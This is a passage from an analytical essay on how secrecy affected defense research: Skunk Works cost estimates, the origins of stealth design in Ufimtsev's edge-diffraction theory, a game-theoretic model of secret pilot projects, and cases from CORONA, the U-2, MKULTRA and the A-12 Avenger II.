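Jack Gordon, a later president of the Skunk Works, described the same kind of barrier to the Moynihan Commission in *Point Paper Response to Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1995). He wrote that 90 percent of the group's work was classified and that the country seemed to be spending more on "protecting us from us". The Air Force would not let Navy or Army special access programs use storage devices that had held its own top secret programs. The Skunk Works could not afford separate supercomputer storage for every program, agency and level of classification. It once destroyed more than $300,000 worth of devices because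 security rules forbade reusing them.

He made a more serious complaint about research. Overclassifying technology, he wrote, stops information from passing between programs and leads to "reinventing the wheel". Critics of compartments predict this duplicated work, and the head of the Skunk Works was reporting it himself. But his paper gives no example of a design that two teams produced separately, so it doesn't show how often this happened or how much it cost.

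Gordon also warned that classifying contracts and financial data inside a corporation makes forecasts less accurate and limits oversight. Lockheed Martin has since reported $1.8 billion in losses on its classified aircraft program. These losses are the kind of problem he warned about, though no public evidence shows that secrecy delayed their discovery.

Customers could reduce the harm from secrecy. On DarkStar, whose existence the Pentagon acknowledged, Lockheed and the Pentagon's research agency agreed early on what needed protection. According to Gordon, this let the team work without unnecessary restraints. But on unacknowledged programs, whose existence is itself secret, each customer's program manager could set separate rules, and inspectors from several agencies might check the same alarms and visitor logs in turn. The Moynihan Commission heard similar complaints from other firms.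 A senior security officer at one large contractor brought it a thick set of forms from different program managers, who often wanted the same information about the same employees.

### What the Skunk Works' leaders thought secrecy cost

In his memoir, Rich estimates that classification adds as much as 25 percent to a manufacturer's costs. He also writes that the Air Force kept the F-117 so secret that its own planners did not know it existed and could not prepare to use it. That secrecy reduced the value of the finished aircraft, whatever its effect on the design work.

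Rich did not want to abolish secrecy. He preferred perimeter security, and he wanted officials to review classified programs every two years to see whether any could be declassified. The *Secrecy & Government Bulletin*, a newsletter critical of government secrecy, covered his criticism under the headline "Skunk Works Chief Blasts Secrecy Policy" and found it doubly remarkable because people so often cite the F-117 as a classified program that worked.

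Rich's successor, Mullin, liked the secrecy more than Rich had. He told the Los Angeles Times (2006) that few people appreciate "how absolute the wall is", and that it kept him and his colleagues focused on the work. Rich had compared himself to a rabbi who hits a hole-in-one on a Saturday and can't tell anyone. Both men were talking mainly about the wall between the group and everyone else, so their disagreement has little bearing on whether colleagues should hide things from one another.

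Secrecy also slowed hiring. Gordon reported that most new employees needed a final clearance before they could start, which took three to six months on average and sometimes a year. The Skunk Works prided itself on finishing an airframe in 143 days, and clearing a new engineer could take longer than that. An employee who could not be cleared for a program would probably lose the job.

### Official estimates

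The best official figures come from the Joint Security Commission, which studied security for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. *Understanding Security Costs* (Joint Security Commission, 1994) estimated direct security costs as a share of a program's total operating costs, whereas Rich described what secrecy added to a manufacturer's costs. If an aircraft would cost $100 million without secrecy, adding 25 percent brings it to $125 million, and secrecy accounts for 20 percent of that total. The table gives each estimate in both forms.

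| Type of program or estimate | Share of total cost | Addition to the cost of the other work |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0.5 to 1% | 0.5 to 1% |
| Acknowledged or ordinary classified | 1 to 3% | 1 to 3% |
| Unacknowledged | 3 to 10% | 3 to 11% |
| Rich's estimate | Up to 20% | Up to 25% |
| One special access program manager's estimate | Up to 40% | Up to 67% |

Rich's upper limit is about twice the top of the commission's range for unacknowledged programs. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the commission counted only direct costs, such as guards, document clerks, safes and alarms. The commission compared the whole cost of security to an iceberg, with inefficiency and lost opportunities below the waterline.

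It gives two examples of these hidden costs. A defense firm on the West Coast had to send staff regularly to a secret site near Boston. To hide the connection, the program's manager made them take a roundabout route and change planes. Another contractor needed to move 170 people who already had clearances onto a contract for the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency insisted on new personal histories and judged every case again. After six months it had processed 32. The extra flights and idle months cost money, but an accountant would probably not have recorded them as security expenses.

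If Rich meant to include costs like these, his figure and the commission's could both be right. The commission suspected that the hidden costs were very large but had no way to measure them. The 40 percent figure came from one program manager, so at most it shows how bad an extreme case might be.

National totals don't settle how much secrecy cost. *Overview*, the first chapter of the Moynihan Commission's report on government secrecy, put security spending for 1995 at more than $5.6 billion, excluding the CIA, with $2.7 billion spent by government and $2.9 billion by industry. But in 1989 an aerospace trade association had put industry's costs alone at $13.8 billion. Industry is unlikely to have cut its security spending by almost 80 percent in six years. The trade association extrapolated from 14 large firms and the later survey from 23 companies, so a difference in method probably explains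 much of the gap.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, studied these costs in 1972 and again in 1993. In 1994, the Joint Security Commission still called them "an elusive target". Later official totals are higher. According to Aftergood (2009), in *Secrecy Conceals Some Classification Costs*, government and industry together spent $9.85 billion protecting classified information in 2008. None of these totals separates out special access programs, so they can't confirm or refute Rich's 25 percent.

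The Pentagon may not have known how much secrecy there was or what it cost either. A committee reviewed its special access programs every year, but the Moynihan Commission found that these reviews did not always look at the programs' special security features or what they cost.

The A-12's price per aircraft doubled before it flew, so even a 25 percent surcharge is modest by comparison and would not cripple an aircraft program. But all these estimates cover money and staff time, not lost ideas. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy thought such intangible costs difficult, if not impossible, to quantify.

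### How far to trust the insiders

Nearly everything public about the group's daily work comes from people who ran it or worked for it, and some of their figures are wrong. In his memorial essay, Rich writes that Johnson promised the XP-80 prototype in ninety days, but also that the team finished in 143 days, "37 days under schedule". These can't both be true, and Johnson remembered a promise of 180 days, which fits the 37. Rich also puts the saving on the U-2 at about $2 million, but the declassified contract figures show about $3.5 million. These errors don't make the group look better than it was, so they suggest carelessness more than boasting. They are still a reason not to rely heavily on a round figure like 25 percent.

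Secrecy also shaped the memoir. Rich told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that there was a lot he couldn't talk about without breaking classification rules. The Online Archive of California's *Ben R. Rich Papers*, a guide to the documents he left, lists material on "classification issues" among the drafts of the book. He could probably say least about the projects with the most internal secrecy, so the memoir may make the Skunk Works look more open on the inside than it was.

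Johnson's rules have a different weakness as evidence, since they record what he wanted rather than what happened. In rule 6 he told managers not to surprise the customer with sudden overruns, but the A-12's costs kept rising. Nicolai admits that specifications grew longer even within the group, from 35 pages for the original U-2 in 1954 to 91 for a later version, the TR-1, in 1979. The free exchange of information could also have eroded as projects grew.

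The authors also had a commercial interest in what they recommended. Nicolai was recommending his employer's methods to an audience concerned with the cost of weapons. Gordon wanted fewer security rules and wanted the government to consider a contractor's security record when it set fees, so that security would bring in revenue. A contractor who complains about the cost of secrecy may well be right, but he would gain if officials believed him.

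The insiders are more believable about the working routine. Johnson, Rich and Nicolai all describe close contact between designers, shop workers and managers. They were not independent witnesses, since all three worked for the same company and two had run the group. But where people sat and whom they talked to is easier to remember than a percentage, and many former employees could have contradicted their accounts.

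### Which kind of secrecy the aircraft are evidence about

The Skunk Works is mainly evidence about external secrecy and about internal secrecy toward the rest of Lockheed. Its projects were largely closed off from one another, but people within a project could talk to each other, as scientists could behind the guarded fence at Los Alamos, the wartime atomic bomb laboratory.

The number of people who can talk freely to each other makes a great difference. Rich says the entire design group for the Blackbird (the A-12 and its relatives) had 75 people. Dividing them into five compartments of 15 would have kept about four-fifths of the possible pairs from talking freely. Neither Johnson in his rules nor Nicolai in his commentary recommends such divisions, and Rich describes the reverse in his account of Have Blue.

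The first premise of the argument from the Skunk Works was that its secrecy included compartmentalization. The Skunk Works did keep its projects separate from one another, but there is no good evidence that it divided the people designing a single aircraft, whose success the argument relies on. The group's speed therefore can't show that dividing a research team is harmless. Its president thought the compartments between programs for different customers made engineers repeat one another's work.

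## Where did the idea for the stealth aircraft come from?

The stealth aircraft drew more on new science than anything else the Skunk Works built, so it is the group's best test of whether a closed team can make a discovery by itself. Much of this discovery came from outside the group. Pentagon officials posed the problem, and a Soviet physicist had published an important part of the theory in 1962. Lockheed's engineers realized that an aircraft made of flat panels would be simple enough for a 1970s computer to analyze.

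### Why the target was hard to reach

By the early 1970s, radars could track aircraft from hundreds of miles away, and Soviet-made defenses had shot down many American-made aircraft over Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. In 1974 DARPA and the Air Force began a program to cut the distance at which Soviet radars could detect an American aircraft by a factor of ten. According to the historian Westwick's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021), this meant reducing the aircraft's radar cross-section by a factor of 10,000.

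The factor is so large because radio waves spread out. A radar pulse weakens with the square of the distance on its way to the aircraft, and the echo weakens with the square of the distance again on its way back. The power *P* that returns to the radar is therefore

*P* = *K*σ / *R*⁴

where *R* is the distance, σ is the radar cross-section, and *K* depends on the radar's power, antenna and wavelength. A radar needs some minimum power to notice an echo, so its detection range is proportional to the fourth root of σ. The table shows what this means for a radar that can detect an ordinary aircraft 200 miles away.

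| Cross-section divided by | Detection range | Warning if the aircraft flies at 600 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 miles | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 168 miles | 17 minutes |
| 16 | 100 miles | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 36 miles | 4 minutes |
| 10,000 | 20 miles | 2 minutes |

Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section achieves very little. Lockheed had used radar-absorbing materials on the SR-71, but most of a 10,000-fold reduction had to come from an aircraft's shape.

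Shape matters because a flat sheet of metal acts like a mirror. A one-square-meter panel that faces a radar with a 3-centimeter wavelength has a radar cross-section of about 14,000 square meters, because it sends the energy straight back in a narrow beam. If the panel tilts by 30 degrees, the beam misses the radar and the cross-section drops to about one square meter. Most of the remaining echo comes from the panel's edges, which the usual method of calculating it handled badly.

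### Ufimtsev's theory of edges

That method, called physical optics, starts from the electric currents that a radar wave sets up in a metal surface. These currents give off the waves that make up the echo. To estimate the currents, a physicist treats every illuminated spot as part of an endless flat sheet and assumes that no current flows on the side in shadow. This works well in the middle of a large smooth surface, but not beside a sharp edge.

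After joining the Soviet Defense Ministry's main radar institute in 1954, Pyotr Ufimtsev was assigned to work out how complicated bodies such as missiles and aircraft scatter radar waves. In *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, Ufimtsev (1962) divided the current that radar waves induce on a body's surface into a "uniform" part, which could already be calculated with physical optics, and a "nonuniform" part, which is strong only within about a wavelength of an edge. The nonuniform current depends almost entirely on the nearby surface, so he could treat each short stretch of edge as part of an infinite wedge, for which physicists had an exact solution by 1902. He took from that solution the part of the echo due to the nonuniform current and added it to the physical-optics result.

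In *50 Лет Физической Теории Дифракции (ФТД)*, a lecture on the first fifty years of his physical theory of diffraction, Ufimtsev (2014) reports that physical optics gave results up to 1,000 times too small for a cone-shaped model of a missile warhead, while his own method agreed reasonably well with experiment. A designer who made an error of that size might expect a radar to detect an aircraft at 20 miles when it would actually detect it at 112.

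The book explains how to calculate the echo from strips, disks, cylinders, cones and wires. It is not about stealth, and somebody else had to think of using the method to design an aircraft with a faint echo.

The common story that the Russian military ignored Ufimtsev's work, repeated in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Denys Overholser, Stealth Pioneer Whose Work Led to the F-117, Dies*, is at best half true. Ufimtsev recalls that his institute used the theory to calculate radar reflections from ballistic missiles. He also studied absorbing coatings for a project that aimed to weaken the scattered waves by a factor of 10,000, the same reduction DARPA sought. His institute was military, but he published in an open journal from 1957, and Westwick notes that he kept up with unclassified American research on the same subject.

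### How the theory reached Lockheed

The US Air Force translated the book in 1971 and approved the translation for public release. The translation dates the original to 1962, but later writers often misdate it. Smithsonian magazine's *Unconventional Weapon* gives 1964, and *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a study DARPA commissioned, gives 1966.

Denys Overholser, a mathematician and radar specialist whom the Skunk Works had hired in 1964 for his knowledge of computers, came across the translation in 1975. Ben Rich, in an account reprinted in Greenspun's *History of Stealth Aircraft* (2016), says Overholser came to his office one April afternoon with what Rich calls the "Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology", which Overholser had found deep inside a long, dense paper.

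By then Lockheed had almost missed its chance to use the discovery, because secrecy between two government agencies nearly kept it out of the competition it eventually won. DARPA had asked other aircraft makers for ideas and left Lockheed out, partly because it did not know about the company's radar work for the CIA on the A-12 and SR-71. Lockheed heard about the project anyway, but it needed the CIA's permission to tell DARPA about that work. Van Atta and colleagues recount that Lockheed applied too late for a funded contract and had to take part at its own expense. DARPA's *Stealth* mentions a contract for one dollar.

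Officials at first classified the stealth program as Confidential, the lowest level. They made it a special access program only in 1976, according to Westwick. Overholser's discovery, his computer program and the first faceted design all date from 1975. The central idea therefore came before special access rules applied to the program, although people often cite the F-117 as a success for those rules. The work still wasn't open in 1975, because the Skunk Works had its own habits of secrecy.

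### Why the aircraft had flat sides

Before 1975 both Lockheed and its main rival, Northrop, predicted radar cross-sections from rules of thumb and physical tests. In less than six weeks, Overholser wrote a program, Echo 1, that could calculate cross-sections. It worked only for shapes made of flat panels, or facets.

A radar echo is the sum of the waves reflected from every part of the surface. These waves reinforce or cancel one another, depending on how far each has traveled. On a curved surface, the angle and the distance to the radar change from point to point, so a program may have to divide the skin into patches much smaller than the wavelength. With patches a centimeter across, an aircraft with 50 square meters of skin facing the radar has 500,000 of them. The computer has to add them up again for every viewing angle and radar frequency.

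Flat panels allow a shortcut. In outline, the calculation runs like this:

1. The designer describes the aircraft as a set of flat panels and gives the position of each corner.
2. For one viewing direction, the program works out which panels the radar illuminates.
3. Across a flat panel, the strength of the incoming wave is constant and its timing shifts at a steady rate. The sum over all the panel's patches then reduces to a short formula, which needs only the corners and the angle to the radar.
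4. Two panels meet in a straight edge with the same angle along its whole length. Ufimtsev's wedge method applies directly, and a second short formula gives the edge's contribution.
5. The program adds up the panels and edges, allowing for the differences in timing, to get the cross-section from that direction.
6. The designer repeats this for other directions and frequencies, changes the shape, and tries again.

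A few dozen formulas replace hundreds of thousands of patches. Echo 1 was probably cruder than this outline, since DARPA describes it as limited to two-dimensional calculations, but it was good enough to compare shapes before anyone built them.

Accounts differ over who at Lockheed thought of the panels. Smithsonian magazine credits Overholser with realizing that engineers could simplify the equations by redesigning the aircraft instead of waiting for better computers. AirVectors, an aviation history website, credits Bill Schroeder, a mathematician who took the idea to Overholser.

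Stealth did not require the flat sides, which were a concession to the limits of computers at the time. Overholser believed the F-117's wings could have had some curvature, but he could not prove it. By the time the F-117 entered service, Northrop was already flying Tacit Blue, a stealthy test aircraft with curved surfaces.

### From computed shape to aircraft

The first faceted design looked so unlike an airplane that it became known as the "Hopeless Diamond". Overholser predicted that it would reflect one-thousandth as much radar as the D-21 drone. Engineers could check this cheaply by mounting a model on a pole at an outdoor radar range and measuring the echo from every side. The measurements matched Echo 1's predictions.

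Westwick reports that the Skunk Works' managers thought the stealth program too risky and refused to pay for a key experiment. A manager in Lockheed's general aircraft division, outside the Skunk Works, paid for it instead. Several of the main stealth engineers also came from the unclassified side of the company. The Skunk Works' separation from the rest of Lockheed evidently did not stop people and money from coming in, and the project needed both.

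DARPA then gave Lockheed and Northrop four months each to prepare for a contest between large models that could not fly. Northrop's shape, which combined curves with carefully designed edges, did better from the front, but Lockheed's did better overall. Westwick attributes the difference to Lockheed's decision to put its radar experts in charge of the design, while Northrop had compromised between radar and aerodynamics.

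Lockheed won the contract in April 1976 and began building the two Have Blue aircraft. To save money, it left out weapons, cockpit pressurization and in-flight refueling equipment. Nicolai puts the specification at 25 pages, ten fewer than for the original U-2. According to Ponder's *December 1st is an historic day for “stealth” fighters*, test pilot Bill Park made the first flight at Groom Lake, Nevada, just after sunrise on 1 December 1977. That was 20 months after the contract. Only the second aircraft had a radar-absorbing coating. It crashed with two or three flights left to make, but by then it had helped show that a real aircraft could match the models' low radar readings.

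Engineers kept the number of other novelties low. Have Blue used parts that already existed, and the F-117 that followed it borrowed even more:

| Part of the F-117 | Taken from |
|---|---|
| Engines | F/A-18 fighter |
| Computers and flight controls | F-16 fighter |
| Navigation system | B-52 bomber |
| Largest cockpit display | P-3 patrol aircraft |

Lockheed had faced many new problems at once on the A-12, whereas most of the uncertainty on the stealth aircraft was about its shape and coating, which engineers could test on the ground.

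### How the team knew it was right

At each stage the team could check its work against one number, the radar cross-section, which helped it overrule its most famous engineer, Kelly Johnson. Johnson, who had retired as head of the group, believed that aerodynamics should determine an aircraft's shape, and that belief had already suppressed earlier stealth work at Lockheed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth*, Rich recalls Johnson saying of Have Blue, "That'll never fly". According to the Good Science Project, Rich gave the mathematicians the final say over the F-117's design anyway. A measurement on a radar range could settle such a disagreement, whereas in an open field other experts might have settled it by examining both sides' reasoning.

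Outsiders supplied much of what the team needed to set a target for its design and measure the results. Engineers at McDonnell Douglas, a rival firm, were the first to work out how small the cross-section had to be. Hughes Aircraft confirmed their figures, and DARPA made them the goal of the program. Lockheed and Northrop both ran some of their important tests on a range that McDonnell Douglas owned, according to Air & Space magazine's *Technically Speaking*. The government had also paid for two decades of research on measuring faint echoes, which is difficult because slight changes in the setup can greatly alter the readings.

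The Pentagon later provided critics as well, by running programs to defeat stealth alongside the programs to build it. Van Atta and colleagues credit the efforts to defeat it with preserving some independent review despite the secrecy. The Skunk Works could do without open publication partly because the Pentagon arranged for rivals and skeptics who had clearances.

The number also covered only one quality of the aircraft. In January 1984, a few months after the F-117 entered service, each hour of flight required 113 hours of maintenance, and only 11 percent of the fleet was fit for a mission. Mechanics often had to scrape off and replace the radar-absorbing coating to make ordinary repairs. Al Piccirillo, who directed a later Air Force fighter program, told Smithsonian magazine that the aircraft gained "some real capability" only in 1988. Outside reviewers might have spotted the maintenance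 problem earlier, but rushing the aircraft into service probably did more harm than the lack of outside review.

### If the literature had been secret too

If Soviet officials had classified Ufimtsev's book in 1962, Lockheed would still have had physical optics, which is enough to calculate the main reflections from flat panels. It could also have used a competing theory of edges that the American mathematician Joseph Keller proposed at about the same time. But Keller's method gives infinite answers in some directions, including at the boundary of a shadow, where Ufimtsev's gives finite ones. Overholser would have had to find more of his errors by testing models. Lockheed might have built a stealth aircraft anyway, but it had entered the contest late, and a delay of a few months could have let Northrop win.

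It is uncertain how much Lockheed owed to the book. Westwick writes that the American teams, "especially at Northrop", recognized it as a major breakthrough, yet Northrop lost the first contest, so the theory cannot have been Lockheed's only advantage. But Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* (2026) still traces Echo 1 to a translated Soviet paper. This acknowledgment is more believable because a company has little to gain by giving away credit for its best-known invention.

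Losing the rest of the open literature would have hurt the program far more. University groups at Michigan and Ohio State had developed much of the theory of radar scattering since the 1950s. Stealthy shapes tend to be unstable in the air, and NASA and the Air Force had worked for over a decade on computerized controls that could keep an unstable aircraft flying. The program drew on unclassified work from both lines of research.

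Producing the aircraft took more than publication. The translation had been available for four years before Overholser used it, and Soviet engineers could have read the original for thirteen. The book became useful when Overholser, who worked in a closed group, read it with the right problem to solve. But Lockheed could draw on that literature only because other people had published. If Ufimtsev's institute had been as strict as the Pentagon, which did not admit that the F-117 existed until November 1988, the Air Force would have had nothing to translate.

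Secrecy did affect the next stealth aircraft. DARPA and the Air Force kept the Lockheed and Northrop teams strictly apart, with one exception that Westwick considers crucial. Lockheed had considered a flying wing, an aircraft without a separate fuselage, for the project that became Tacit Blue. DARPA gave that project to Northrop, but a few DARPA managers with access to both teams' work liked Lockheed's idea and hinted at it to Northrop. Northrop chose another layout for Tacit Blue and later used the flying wing for the B-2 bomber.

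## Did secrecy help these projects, or did they succeed for other reasons?

Secrecy probably helped some of these projects start, because it let people try ideas that their superiors did not want to answer for. There is little evidence that it made engineers more productive once work had begun. The Navy's A-12 Avenger II, a stealth attack plane unrelated to the CIA's A-12, was also a special access program, but it never flew. General Dynamics built the F-16 fighter prototype openly and took about as long as the Skunk Works did with Have Blue.

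### How secrecy can get a project started

Joseph and Poznansky argue that secret agencies innovate partly because of their secrecy. They make the argument with a mathematical model in which a researcher has an idea and her manager decides whether the agency will use it. Before he decides, someone can run a pilot study, such as a laboratory test or a prototype.

Each step carries a political penalty, such as blame for waste, an accident or illegal conduct. The penalty is *k* for the pilot study and *c* for deploying the finished product. Whoever authorizes a step bears its full penalty, and the other person bears only a fraction of it, *x*, for working in the same place. If the product proves useful, both benefit equally.

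In an open agency, a researcher needs her manager's permission to run a pilot study. In a secret agency, she can run it without telling him and show him the results if they are good. She then bears the full political cost of the pilot, and he bears the full cost of deployment if he approves it. This arrangement, called cost passing, lets researchers run pilots that their managers would not authorize.

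Three more quantities are needed. Let *e*₀ be the expected value of the product before anyone tests it, λ the chance that the pilot goes well enough for the manager to deploy the product, and *e*₁ its expected value in that case. The pilot may also improve the product by an amount θ. If the researcher and the manager face the same costs, only a secret agency will pursue the idea when all of these conditions hold:

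1. *e*₀ < *c*. Deploying the idea untested is not worthwhile. (The article prints *k* here, but a manager who skips the pilot pays only for deployment, so the reasoning requires *c*.)
2. λ(*e*₁ + θ − *c*) < *k*. The manager expects to gain less from the pilot than he would pay for authorizing it, so he refuses.
3. λ(*e*₁ + θ − *xc*) > *k*. The researcher expects to gain more from the pilot than she would pay for running it, so she goes ahead.

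The second and third conditions differ only in that the manager expects to bear a deployment cost of *c* and the researcher expects to bear *xc*. The researcher is willing to take the risk because the manager will bear most of the later cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *k* is 1, *c* is 4 and *x* is 0.25. The pilot doesn't improve the product, which has a 0.3 chance of success and is worth 6 if it succeeds. The table shows what each person can expect.

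| | Manager | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 0 | 0 |
| Open pilot | 0.3 × (6 − 4) − 1 = −0.4 | 0.3 × (6 − 1) − 0.25 = 1.25 |
| Secret pilot | 0.3 × (6 − 4) − 0.25 = 0.35 | 0.3 × (6 − 1) − 1 = 0.5 |

The researcher would rather have permission, but the manager would refuse it because an open pilot is worth −0.4 to him. She therefore runs the pilot in secret, which is worth 0.5 to her and 0.35 to him.

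The manager is also better off not knowing about the pilot. If he discovered it, he would have to either authorize it, for −0.4, or stop it, for 0. He would stop it and lose the 0.35. He therefore prefers not to look, even if he could learn everything without effort. In most models of this kind, managers monitor their staff whenever it takes no effort, and staff hide things because they want something different from the manager, but here both people place the same value on each outcome.

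If the other numbers stay the same, secrecy matters only when the chance of success is between 0.2 and 0.5. Below 0.2 even the researcher gives up, and above 0.5 the manager will approve the pilot openly. More than half of the secret pilots in this example therefore fail, while more than half of the open ones succeed. If real secret projects also fail more often, that would not prove that secrecy harms research, because secret groups may be trying riskier ideas.

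Secrecy also lets the researcher lie about her results. After the pilot, she would gain from deploying anything worth more than 1, which is her share of the deployment cost, while the manager wants only products worth more than 4. If the pilot suggests a value of 2, she is tempted to report 6. Their interests would match if deployment cost her 16, because her quarter share would then be 4, but she would then run the pilot only if it cost her less than 0.6. An honest secret researcher must therefore be what Joseph and Poznansky call an "unscrupulous patriot", someone who cares a great deal about avoiding the deployment of a bad product and rather little about what happens during the research.

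### CORONA, a satellite with two possible sponsors

CORONA, the first American spy satellite, grew out of an Air Force program called Weapons System 117L, for which Lockheed won a contract. That program was classified, but it was open inside the government. Air Force Secretary Donald Quarles ruled that nobody could build a mock-up or experimental vehicle without his approval, and the Air Force reported the details to Congress.

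Quarles had reasons for refusing to approve a serious development program. Nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit, President Eisenhower was promoting the peaceful use of space, and the administration wanted to cut defense spending it did not consider critical. In the model's terms, the research cost was low but the benefit was very uncertain.

Colonel Frederic Oder, who worked on the satellite, then helped devise a plan called Second Story. The Air Force would announce that it had canceled the program in favor of a scientific satellite, and the CIA would secretly restart the original program and speed it up. Eisenhower apparently approved CORONA in a handwritten note on the back of an envelope.

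The CIA could do this because its director was allowed to spend "unvouchered" funds, money that an agency can spend without explaining what it is for. It had already used such funds for the U-2. In February 1955, according to the National Security Archive, senior CIA official Richard Bissell wrote a $1.25 million check and mailed it to Kelly Johnson's home, because Lockheed needed cash before the two sides had signed a contract. Outside scrutiny of the CIA's spending remained weak for decades. In 2001 a General Accounting Office official testified that the office had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s.

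CORONA is useful evidence because the same idea went to the Air Force and the CIA, and the Air Force, the more open of the two, turned it down. Hiding the program from the Soviet Union can't explain the difference, because the Air Force was already doing that. The CIA could also hide it from most of the American government.

But the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, before Eisenhower approved CORONA. Sputnik proved that satellites worked and made Americans much more anxious to have them, so the Air Force might have changed its mind too. Joseph and Poznansky acknowledge this and effectively treat the period after Sputnik as a separate case.

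The events also fit the model only loosely. Oder and his colleagues looked for another sponsor, and the president himself agreed. They did not run a secret pilot and then surprise Quarles with the results. CORONA may therefore be evidence that it helps to have more than one agency that can fund an idea, whether or not the second one is secret. Joseph and Poznansky come close to this view when they conclude that a diversity of institutions may be best.

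### The U-2's first rejection

Joseph and Poznansky apply the same reasoning to the U-2, which the Air Force also turned down. In 1953 an Air Force office asked for a spy plane that could fly at 70,000 feet, and it received four proposals:

| Company | Promised altitude | Air Force decision |
|---|---|---|
| Martin | 64,000 feet | Funded, as a modified B-57 bomber |
| Fairchild | 67,200 feet | Rejected |
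| Bell | 69,500 feet | Funded, as the X-16 |
| Lockheed | Just over 70,000 feet | Rejected |

Air Force officers objected that Lockheed's design had a single engine of an unproven type and no ordinary landing gear. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bomber force, told Lockheed that he could put cameras in his bombers. The design survived because Edwin Land's panel of scientists heard about it. The panel usually met in groups of fewer than ten, and few members of Congress knew it existed. The panel studied the design in detail before recommending it to the CIA and Eisenhower.

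The Air Force's decision to reject Lockheed's proposal was more reasonable than this makes it sound. Before the U-2 flew, Lockheed replaced the engine with the one Air Force engineers had considered the most powerful available. The Air Force was also paying for Bell's X-16, which was expected to fly almost as high. If the X-16 had worked, rejecting Lockheed would mainly have meant that the United States got its spy plane later.

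Land's panel also may not have needed protection from blame. Its members were advisers studying a design on paper, which costs little and breaks no rules, and Eisenhower approved the aircraft before Lockheed had built one. Secrecy mattered more afterward, when it let the CIA pay Lockheed quickly and keep the project away from the Pentagon's bureaucracy, as Eisenhower wanted.

### MKULTRA, where the same cover protected abuse

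In April 1953 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, authorized the chemist Sidney Gottlieb to run MKULTRA, a search for ways to control people's minds. American officials believed that the Soviet Union and China had already found some. Dulles exempted the first $300,000 from financial controls and, by one account, told the agency's bookkeepers to pay the bills on the signatures of Gottlieb and his superior.

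Gottlieb's group gave LSD to people who did not know they were taking it. In San Francisco, sex workers brought men to a CIA safe house, where agency staff drugged and watched them. The group also experimented on prisoners overseas.

The managers behaved much as the model predicts. Frank Olson, a civilian who worked for the Army, fell to his death from a hotel window in the weeks after CIA staff secretly gave him LSD. Internal investigators found that Gottlieb's division had not taken normal precautions, but they did not examine the rest of MKULTRA. Dulles sent Gottlieb a critical letter that had no effect on his career. When the program became public in the 1970s, the consequences also fell mainly on Gottlieb, the researcher. Victims' families sued him, and a court let one case proceed. Richard Helms, a more senior official who had known part of what was happening, escaped because nobody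 alleged that he was directly involved in the drugging.

Gottlieb eventually concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful to spies. In the model, a failed pilot ends the project, but this one took nearly a decade to end. A Senate committee later found that the tests had continued for years after the danger was known, and said this showed "a fundamental disregard for the value of human life".

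MKULTRA also shows a problem with how the model measures research cost, *k*. It includes only the blame, prosecution or bad conscience that officials expect to suffer. Harm to the people they drugged counts only if it leads to one of these. In the model, a secret project can therefore be worth 0.35 to a manager and 0.5 to a researcher even if it does great harm to everyone else.

Joseph and Poznansky acknowledge this. They suggest that Congress may tolerate the arrangement because it wants the inventions, or because closer oversight would increase the risk of leaks. But their evidence for the researchers' motives is indirect. Gottlieb never explained why he kept the worst details from his superiors, and he destroyed the program's files on Helms's order. Helms also knew more than an ignorant manager would. In 1953 he described LSD as "dynamite" and asked to be told whenever anyone intended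 to use it.

### What cost passing leaves out

Cost passing explains why some projects start, but not how well people work on them. In the model, a pilot has the same chance of success whether it is open or secret. If secrecy prevents researchers from consulting someone who could help, a secret pilot's real chance will be lower. In the worked example, the researcher gains nothing from a secret pilot if secrecy cuts the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.2, so a modest loss of outside advice could cancel the benefit.

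The model also requires only one barrier, between the team and the people above it. Ten researchers can share everything with one another and still hide a pilot project from their manager. Dividing them into compartments would make their research harder without protecting the manager any better. Joseph and Poznansky say that secrecy is most useful early, and that even secret agencies may share ideas widely later. Their argument is therefore compatible with what critics say about barriers between colleagues.

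In business, a "skunk works" is usually a group housed away from a company's main operations, and it is only sometimes secret. Managers who imitate Lockheed's group therefore often copy its independence without its secrecy. Digitopoly's *What does a Skunk Works do?*, an essay on how businesses use the term, describes a small group at Microsoft that investigated the internet in 1994, before Bill Gates took much interest. Its members risked their jobs until they got his attention.

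It is hard to credit secrecy for the Skunk Works' success because its best-known projects also had small staffs, a leader with wide authority, a customer who paid promptly, an urgent purpose and talented engineers. Most of Johnson's fourteen rules are about these other advantages. The U-2 had nearly all of them. The CIA's headquarters for the project had only 25 people, according to a historian's notes published by the National Security Archive. To isolate the effect of secrecy, we need projects that had either secrecy or these other advantages, but not both.

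### The Avenger II, a secret failure

In 1984 the Pentagon directed the Navy to develop a stealth attack plane for aircraft carriers. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) describes the project as a special access program from the start. In January 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won a contract to build eight test aircraft for at most $4.777 billion, with the first flight due in June 1990. The Navy canceled the contract in January 1991, before any aircraft had flown. By then the Navy's program office expected the contract to cost $7.5 billion, 57 percent more than the ceiling. With the government's in-house costs included, the office expected a total of $8.4 billion, and independent Pentagon analysts expected $10.6 billion.

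The Avenger II had several of the Skunk Works' advantages besides secrecy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991), it had been naval aviation's top priority since 1984, and its program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, had full authority and a small staff. The aircraft still ended up 8,000 pounds overweight and 18 months late.

Its other circumstances were much worse than the U-2's. The two companies had too little experience with the advanced composite materials they needed for a stealthy airframe. They allowed nine months to get from design to assembly, which normally took fourteen. They also had a fixed-price contract for an aircraft that was bound to have unexpected costs.

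The companies were also on opposing teams in the competition for the Air Force's next fighter. A Pentagon analyst told the magazine that each company had technology that would have helped the Avenger II but would not share it with the other. If the analyst was right, this refusal to share hurt the aircraft's development, but it came from commercial rivalry and would probably have happened without any security rules.

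### How restricted access affected oversight

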